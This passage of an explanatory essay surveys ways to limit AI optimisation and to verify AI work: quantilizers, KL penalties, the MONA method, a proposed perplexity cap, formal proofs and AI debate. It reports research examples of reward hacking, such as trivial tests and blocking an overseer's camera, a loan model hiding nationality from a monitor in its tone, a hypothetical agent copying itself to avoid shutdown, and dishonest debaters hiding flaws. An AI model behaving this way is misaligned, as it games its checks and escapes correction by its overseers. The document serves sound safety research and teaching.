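A system can also optimise for long-term results when each of its jobs is short. If the firm scores its router on how many customers it keeps over a year, and retrains it on those scores, training may favour behaviour that keeps customers over the year, even though every route takes a second to plan. Services that share records or call one another can likewise form a system with a much longer horizon than any one of them. Drexler's argument works best where someone keeps the tasks separate and judges each result individually. The demand for agents that work for hours on their own suggests that many companies won't do that.

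### When the limit is real

The three versions rely on four conditions, which different systems meet to different degrees.

| System | Closed action space | Correct model of consequences | Short horizon | Pursues the stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, the rules of chess | No, it plans for the whole game | Yes |
| Router that only displays a route | Yes | As good as the map | Yes | Yes |
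| Neural network that only displays a route | Yes | Unknown | Usually | Uncertain |
| Agent that can send emails, spend money and run code | No | No | Depends on the task | Uncertain |

A system doesn't have to meet all four conditions. The chess engine's long horizon is harmless because its actions are confined to the board. A closed action space is also the only condition that protects people from a machine with the wrong goal. If a chess engine had learned to lose on purpose, the harm would be limited to lost games, but an agent with open tools and the same fault could do damage anywhere those tools reach.

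Once the machine's tools are unrestricted, the other conditions matter much more. A ban then works only if the machine's model correctly predicts the consequences of the plans that score highest. A short deadline removes many of the reasons to gather resources or avoid shutdown, but the machine can still do harm before then. The machine must also follow both limits when it plans. Engineers can ensure this in a conventional planner, whose code applies the ban to every plan, but they have to test whether a trained model follows a rule it has only read in its instructions.

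Even a system with a closed action space can have effects beyond its permitted actions when people act on its output. The router only displays a list of streets, but a driver then follows that list in a three-tonne van. If the dispatcher passes on every list without reading it, the router can in effect send the van anywhere on the map.

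## Ways to limit how hard a machine optimises

Bans and closed action spaces limit what a machine can do. Other methods limit how hard it searches, because a weaker search is less likely to find plans that score well on a proxy but serve the real aim badly. These methods all reduce performance somewhat, and they differ in what they guarantee.

### Satisficing

Satisficing means accepting any plan that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. A router that satisfices might return the first route it finds that takes less than 100 minutes. This often works well because the router will usually stop long before it comes across a street with badly mistyped data. But the threshold doesn't determine which of the acceptable plans the machine picks. If the first route it finds under 100 minutes uses the back lane past the school, it will send the van that way.

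A modest target can even rule out harmless plans. The parcel agent described earlier could keep working, with a 20 per cent chance that the owner would switch it off at 200 parcels, or it could copy itself to another computer and be sure of 490. If the owner asks for a 95 per cent chance of at least 400 parcels, only the plan to copy itself is good enough. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that a satisficer might also build a maximiser, since a program that pursues the highest possible score is an effective way to get an acceptable one.

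### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the routes that experienced dispatchers draw up. It ranks these by expected utility and keeps the top fraction q. It then picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

This gives a guarantee about harm that takes only a few lines to derive. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so dividing by q makes their new probabilities add up to 1:

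Q(a) = p(a) / q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution, so with q = 0.01 a quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the dispatchers would. Nobody has to write down c for the bound to hold, so it also covers kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

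Suppose one in 100,000 of the dispatchers' routes leads to a serious accident. In the worst case, all the dangerous routes have high scores, and the quantilizer picks one once in 1,000 rounds, while a maximiser could pick one every morning. The table shows the trade-off for several values of q, assuming that the router's scores are exact and that the dispatchers' driving times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

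| Fraction kept (q) | Average time saved | Harm, at most | Chance of an accident, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating the dispatchers) | 0 minutes | 1 times the base | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 minutes | 10 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 minutes | 100 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 33.7 minutes | 1,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 39.6 minutes | 10,000 times | 1 in 10 |

The best of a million routes would save 48.6 minutes, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 misses nearly half of that saving. Halving q adds one bit of optimisation power, measured against the dispatchers' routes, and doubles the worst-case harm. The time saved grows much more slowly than the worst-case harm, so small departures from imitating the dispatchers save the most time relative to the harm they risk.

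Taylor also showed that no other method does better under the same limit on harm. If no route may become more than 100 times as likely, a quantilizer gets the highest possible average score by raising the best routes to that limit and dropping the rest. Picking the best of 100 random routes stays within the same limit but saves only 25.1 minutes.

Even rare disasters in the base distribution can make the guarantee worthless. If one in 1,000 of the dispatchers' routes ends in disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten chance of picking such a route. If one in 100 does, and those routes score highest because they are the fastest, it picks one every time. An owner who makes q smaller to save more time therefore needs to know that disasters are much rarer than q, which is hard to establish for events that have hardly ever happened.

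A safe base distribution also makes brilliant ideas rare. The odds of a person playing Move 37 were 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that started from human moves would play it at most once in 100 such positions. The same limit keeps delegation rare. If people would build and launch a maximiser one time in a million, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000.

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the bound applies to each choice separately. Suppose a harmful plan needs three steps, each of which a dispatcher would take one time in 1,000. She would complete the plan one time in a billion. A quantilizer that chose each step separately could take each one one time in ten and complete the plan one time in 1,000, a million times as often as the dispatcher. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but requires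 a trustworthy distribution over them.

One can approximate a quantilizer for a single decision by drawing 10,000 routes and picking one of the best 100 at random. Training a model to behave this way is harder, and how to do it is an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models already use a looser limit of this kind. During reinforcement learning they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

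average reward − β × KL divergence from the base distribution

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this formula multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, an answer that scores five points more than another becomes about 148 times as likely relative to it. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

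A limit on KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer's limit on each action, because KL divergence is an average over all the model's behaviour. A router can take a one-in-a-billion route on 1 per cent of mornings and still have a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a much larger divergence, 4.6 nats, but it would take that route at most once in ten million mornings.

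Early stopping means ending training before the model has maximised its reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true reward as early stopping, and didn't raise the true reward the model reached at a given divergence. Both methods work best when someone can measure true reward during training and notice when it starts to fall.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains why this becomes harder with more capable systems. A policy's distance from the original model is not directly related to how dangerous or hard to supervise it is. It is also hard to judge how strong the penalty should be if people can't tell when the model is exploiting its reward. The paper raises a similar objection to quantilizers, since someone has to decide which fraction q is safe and which base distribution is right.

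The logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues gives developers some guidance on how strong to make the limit, but it leaves a wide range. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 13.3 nats, while the method they construct makes full use of only about 6.7. The rule also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, so developers can't use it to work out how to avoid rare disasters.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

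Farquhar and his co-workers at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that limits how far ahead training optimises. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it are high, however much later they arrive. MONA counts only the reward for the current step and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later:

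- ordinary reinforcement learning maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- MONA maximises r₁ + approval of step 1

The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the step led to. Suppose the parcel agent copies itself to a rented computer on Monday and delivers more parcels by Friday as a result. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the copying, even if nobody noticed it. Under MONA, the agent gets credit on Monday only for steps that the overseer can see are useful. If she sees no use for the copying, it earns no credit, even if she doesn't recognise that it is dangerous.

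The researchers tested the method in three artificial settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

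In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. Changing the nationality on an application affected this model's decisions but not those of the model trained with MONA.

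The monitor in this experiment made surprisingly little difference. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a small grid called Camera Dropbox. An agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole. An agent that planned only one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, did not learn to do this. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without any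 hacking.

These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model then learned to influence the frozen copy through its tone, and the hacking returned. An overseer who hires better forecasters has a similar problem, because the forecasters may correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it will come from a hack. A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, didn't distinguish the methods, since the agents never settled into stable collusion under either.

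MONA is less restrictive than imitation. If the overseer's approval correctly measures how well an expert could continue from each position, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with this method, because people didn't foresee what the move was for. Training that rewards only what overseers can recognise as useful will avoid harmful plans but also miss some excellent ones.

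MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that takes one step. A programming model can still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. Training can also reward the agent for making each step look better to the overseer than it is. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm, which is difficult for an agent that can run any command. MONA doesn't remove a goal that the model acquired in earlier training, either. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still usually detect and correct.

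*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox (2026)*, a follow-up study, shows how much MONA depends on the overseer. It confirmed from the published data that ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time, and that MONA with perfect approval never did. It then replaced the perfect approval with approval from trained models. The best of these also prevented all hacking, but in most runs this was because the agent achieved nothing. It completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. The tests used small training budgets, so a better-trained overseer might do much better, but nobody has yet shown that an overseer can learn enough foresight without making hacking possible again.

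### The call for a principled limit

Maier and colleagues want a limit on optimisation for all general-purpose AI. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on how far the proxy can diverge from the real aim. Nobody can specify the real aim of a general-purpose system exactly, so nobody can calculate that divergence or predict when more optimisation will start to make results worse. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use models too small to be optimised beyond a certain point.

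The case for a limit is that nobody knows how much optimisation is dangerous, but this also means nobody knows where to set the limit. Engineers can restrict a bridge to half the load that would break it because they know what that load is. Without a known breaking point, a developer can't tell whether a margin is generous or whether the system has already passed that point. The argument therefore supports caution in general but no specific figure, and two developers who accept it could choose limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

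Their two remedies also conflict with their own analysis of training errors. A smaller model increases approximation error, and stopping training early usually increases optimisation error. Both errors are part of the gap that worries them. They could reply that estimation error matters more, and that stopping early often reduces it. Even so, limiting training does not limit the search a model does after training. A model of fixed size can still write longer chains of reasoning, or generate a thousand answers and submit the best.

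Where mistakes do little harm, developers can find the point at which more optimisation makes results worse by going past it and then turning back, as Gao and colleagues did with their reward models. Maier and his co-authors are most concerned about losses of control that can't be undone, which developers using this method could discover only when it was too late.

### A cap based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a quantity that developers could use for a common limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. If the model gives a probability P to each token that actually comes next, then

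loss = average of −ln P

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports models' loss on a set of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

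He proposes that companies agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, adopted the general idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if the safeguards have to meet a demanding standard, but fair if companies can declare their own safeguards sufficient.

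Companies would have little time to agree on the standard. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would leave out much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

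A comparison in Kaplan's data, which The Rupture Brief reports, supports his point about what the measure leaves out. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. The difference came from what happened after pretraining. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, those with a given perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put all their effort into the stages after pretraining.

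For the problem of imperfect objectives, Kaplan's objection is even stronger than these figures suggest. Pretraining largely produces the base distribution, while reinforcement learning and searches such as best-of-n push the model towards a high score on a proxy. Overoptimisation occurs during reinforcement learning and search, but a cap on perplexity limits only the quality of the base model. A complete limit would have to cover these methods as well as pretraining, and Pachocki does say that the common limits should also use other measurements.

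The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests its models on its own code and models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4, and the second model looks much closer to any limit. Companies could correct for both differences by dividing the loss by the number of characters and using a shared test, but the test would have to stay out of everyone's training data.

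### The cost of limiting alone

A firm that limits its router can lose customers to one that doesn't. If a typical round takes 100 minutes and the scores are exact, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cuts it to about 73 minutes, while a rival that searches a million routes cuts it to 51. The rival's van can make about 40 per cent more rounds in the same time.

The rival loses this advantage if its longer search turns up large errors in the map instead of good routes. In the programming experiment, the models trained with MONA likewise did better work than those trained without it. Limits are therefore a greater disadvantage where the objective is reliable than where it is poor. If buyers rewarded real quality, they would favour limited systems where the objective is poor, but they often see the measured score long before they see the harm. In a direct conflict, such as one system defending a network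 that another is attacking, the limited side may be defeated before its better judgement can help.

AI companies have begun to accept such competitive disadvantages on a small scale. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to its essay of 30 November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that publishing its loss figures also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because competitors can now see more clearly where it stands. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a competitor that keeps working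 for those six weeks extends its models' horizon by about 30 per cent.

A common limit would remove this disadvantage among the companies that keep to it. Each would need to know that the others were keeping to it too, and OpenAI's essay names no outside body to check. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without a check of that kind, a company would be holding back on the basis of a score its rival had calculated on private code.

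## Checking a plan one could not have found

Like the dispatcher, an independent evaluator inside an AI company would have to judge work they could not have produced. Verification, or checking that a proposed solution is correct, can be far easier than finding the solution. People who cannot solve a newspaper puzzle, for example, can often still check the answer. The second premise of the loss-of-control argument, that people cannot reliably judge such work, is therefore false as a general claim.

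### Finding and verifying

A typical Sudoku leaves about 50 of its 81 squares blank, so there are 9⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to fill it in. Someone who can't solve the puzzle can still check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 as the factors of the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1. He reportedly spent the Sundays of three years finding them, but his audience could check them with one long multiplication. The same check would have worked if the factors had come from a machine or from someone the audience distrusted.

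Problems like these belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. "Can the van make these twenty stops in under 100 minutes?" is in NP because a suitable route is its own certificate. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch within the same kind of limit. Every question in P is also in NP, and nobody has proved that NP contains anything more. Most researchers believe it does, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one.

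The gap may be smaller than they thought. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that, when searching for values that make a long logical formula true, each extra variable multiplies the time needed by at least some fixed factor. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that refuting it does not establish that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. A method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need about 10³⁰ steps.

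For oversight, the more important limit of NP is that it promises a certificate only for "yes".

| Claim | Short evidence for it | Short evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| This very large Sudoku has a solution | The completed grid | None known in general |
| The van can make these stops in 100 minutes | The route | None known in general |
| This route is the shortest possible | None known in general | A shorter route |
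| No input can crash this program | None known in general | An input that crashes it |

The dispatcher can easily check that a route is good, but not that it is the best. She also wants to know that it won't harm anyone, whatever the traffic does. Although one accident would disprove this, she can't prove it by observing mornings without an accident, however many there are. Showing that something never happens requires a proof, which can be extremely long.

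### Proofs that a machine checks

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write out a proof in full. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules, so the reader has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, describes these steps as so basic that a computer can verify them mechanically, without expertise or persuasion.

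On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus to an extreme degree only for a short time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both versions on 26 October. Mathematicians had not found a proof in 35 years, but anyone can now download this one and check it with Lean.

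Machines can also put human proofs into this form. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. In the process it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

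Readers can learn little from a proof even when it has been checked. OpenAI's models also proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American notes that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". But Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians aren't learning much from the solution. Yuen describes a similar experience in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, with a problem on which he had proved a partial result in 2016. He presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct, because a Lean version apparently exists, but finds the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

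Control often requires only knowing that a plan is correct. The dispatcher doesn't need to know why a route is short if she can check that it is. She does need to understand the machine's work when conditions change and she has to decide whether last year's proof still applies to the vans she has now.

### Verified software

Software engineers often look for crashes by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. But a program that reads only ten bytes has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 38 million years. A proof can cover all of them at once. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

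Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, which state precisely what the program must do. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the tested program crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody will read proofs of that length, but nobody needs to, because Rocq checks them. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared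 fixes for them.

This is the strongest support so far for Barak and Edelman's hope that short-term AI will help people build secure systems. But the guarantee covers only crashes caused by memory errors, so a library that passes can still return wrong answers. It also applies only to one type of processor and to programs that do one thing at a time.

### What the statement says

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose the delivery firm orders a program that provably never delivers a parcel late. A program that never delivers anything meets the specification, and Lean would accept the proof. Other mistakes are less obvious. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so someone who doesn't know this can write a formula that looks familiar but means something else.

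In May 2026, researchers at Meta presented formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks. Quanta Magazine calls the work riddled with errors. Since Lean rejects invalid steps, the errors are probably mostly in definitions and statements, or in steps assumed without proof.

Software has a further gap between the program and its formal description. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run cannot yet establish whether the code is correct, because the proof covers only the formal model and the specification that the AI wrote for itself. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and under which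 assumptions. The project with Theorem closed part of the gap between the program and its formal description by proving properties of the compiled code itself.

Many rules are never written into a specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns software that breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. If the delivery firm's website let one customer redirect another's parcel, nothing would crash, so a tool that looks for crashes would miss the bug. Language models can search for such bugs, and the simplest of the four methods Anthropic tried worked best. Still, somebody has to decide whether the behaviour the models flag is a bug.

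Checking a proof helps most when the statement being proved is much shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a teenager can understand it. A statement that a business plan harms nobody would need a definition of harm, a description of everyone the plan affects and some account of what they might do. Writing that statement would be as hard as writing a complete objective.

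### Plans that resist checking

Some plans have no short justification. Suppose a chess program searches ten turns ahead, five for each side, with 35 legal moves at each turn. It finds a forced win and gives its own move for every possible reply. The person checking the plan does not have to consider alternatives to the program's moves, but she still has to go through every combination of five replies, and there are 52.5 million of them. That is the square root of the number of sequences in the full search, but it is still too many for a person to check. Barak and Edelman's queen sacrifice is a plan of this kind. A computer could check it using the rules of chess, but nobody has such rules for checking a company board's ten-year strategy.

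For both the strategy and the owner's second depot, the deciding evidence doesn't exist when someone has to choose, and more computing can't supply it. Waiting doesn't always help either. Barak and Edelman observe that evaluations of human chief executives tend to be controversial, even though boards can see years of results.

A plan can also consist almost entirely of harmless steps. If one step in a plan of 10,000 does damage, a checker who examines 100 steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of coming across it, and she needs to examine 9,500 for a 95 per cent chance. If the damage comes from two steps that are each harmless alone, there are about 50 million pairs to consider. Expert readers missed the 96 slips in the papers on finite simple groups, even though nobody was trying to hide them.

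### Is verification generally easier?

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, disputed the reassuring view that checking a solution is easier than finding one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that people pick up this intuition from thinking about P and NP. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general.

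His counterexample is the halting problem, where producing a solution is easier than checking one. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as "print 0", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

But the customer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. She can insist on one that comes with a proof that it stops, or with a built-in limit of a million steps. She loses some good programs, but she can check every program she accepts. Mathematicians who accept only proofs in Lean do the same. So the counterexample refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that people will be unable to check the work they order. Whether they can depends on how many valuable plans a machine can put into a checkable form, and for software that number seems to be rising quickly.

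Others argue from experience. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, wrote in 2022 that in practical research and development, verifying work is much easier than generating it in virtually every field. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that a scientific paper takes months or years to write but only hours to review, and that people can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either.

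These examples establish that checking takes little effort, but it can miss a lot. Reviewers passed the 47 papers with errors, though all 96 errors were correctable and the theorem stood, so the reviewers had protected what mattered. Wentworth gives an everyday example in which buyers missed a defect that did matter. Portable air conditioners with a single hose blow indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air into the rest of the home. Buyers still rated them highly because they noticed the cool air near the machine but not the warm air coming in elsewhere. Christiano replied that Wentworth had exaggerated the loss, but the example still shows how a product can improve on everything customers notice while a defect they don't notice persists.

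### Debate

Customers might notice the warm air if a rival manufacturer told them where to look for it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method in *AI safety via debate*. It works as follows:

1. A person asks a question that she can't answer herself, such as whether the firm should lease the second depot.
2. Two AI systems give different answers.
3. They take turns making short statements. Each tries to support its own answer and expose faults in the other's.
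4. The person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the more truthful and useful information.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training repeats the game many times.

The method rests on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The debater who favours the lease might cite a forecast of 500 parcels a day. The other debater can point out that the forecast counts one large customer twice, so the owner has to check only that customer.

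A judge who can carry out only checks that take polynomial time can settle the questions in NP if a single machine presents her with evidence. Irving and colleagues also proved that in an idealised debate, where both debaters play perfectly, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

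In the chess example, one debater claims a forced win and the other denies it. They play out the disputed line for ten turns, and the judge looks only at the final position. The first debater can answer every reply if the claim is true, but otherwise the second knows a reply that refutes it and will play it. The extra power comes from the opponent's incentive to lead the judge to a faulty line, which lets her inspect one line instead of 52.5 million.

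Perfect play is a large assumption, since finding the refutation may take an impractically long search. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides all the possible factors into a hundred ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing any factor, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the hundred assertions is false. To say which, it would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that for such a number in a reasonable time.

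In this example the honest debater could show the judge the test. On many questions it has nothing like it to show, and can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who dismissed every long argument on those grounds would also dismiss the correct ones.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each smaller claim and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point alone.

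A bet shows why this helps. Suppose exactly one of the hundred ranges contains a factor, and the estimator gives each range a 99 per cent chance of containing none. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can pick a range and bet at those odds that it is empty. She wins 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points once, so on average she gains nothing, even though the estimator hasn't located the mistake.

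Under certain assumptions, an honest debater in this game can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The most restrictive assumption is stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences between the probabilities. If an argument depends on a hundred independent steps, it is certain to hold when every step is certain, but only 37 per cent likely to hold when every step is 99 per cent likely, and a human judge can hardly tell a certain step from a 99 per cent likely one. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts, for example one with several independent lines of evidence, and nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

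### Experiments with debate

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only four or six pixels. Two debaters claimed different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Later experiments used reading comprehension questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
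|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 4 pixels | Classifier | Random pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues, 6 pixels | Classifier | Random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | One adviser, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Language model | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

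Debate clearly helped in all of these settings, but they favour it because the judges lacked information that a debater could supply by revealing a pixel or quoting the story. A person judging a superhuman plan may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with weak language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked access to a text and gave mixed results when the judge could see everything.

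*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agree with a single, unopposed adviser more often as the adviser gets stronger. A stronger adviser therefore makes judges less accurate when it argues for assigned answers. In the paper's own study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a model that they knew was usually right. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to their accuracy overall, but improved it on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters.

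In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled contests between overseers and the systems they supervise, and found that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between the two widens.

### Teaching people what the machine knows

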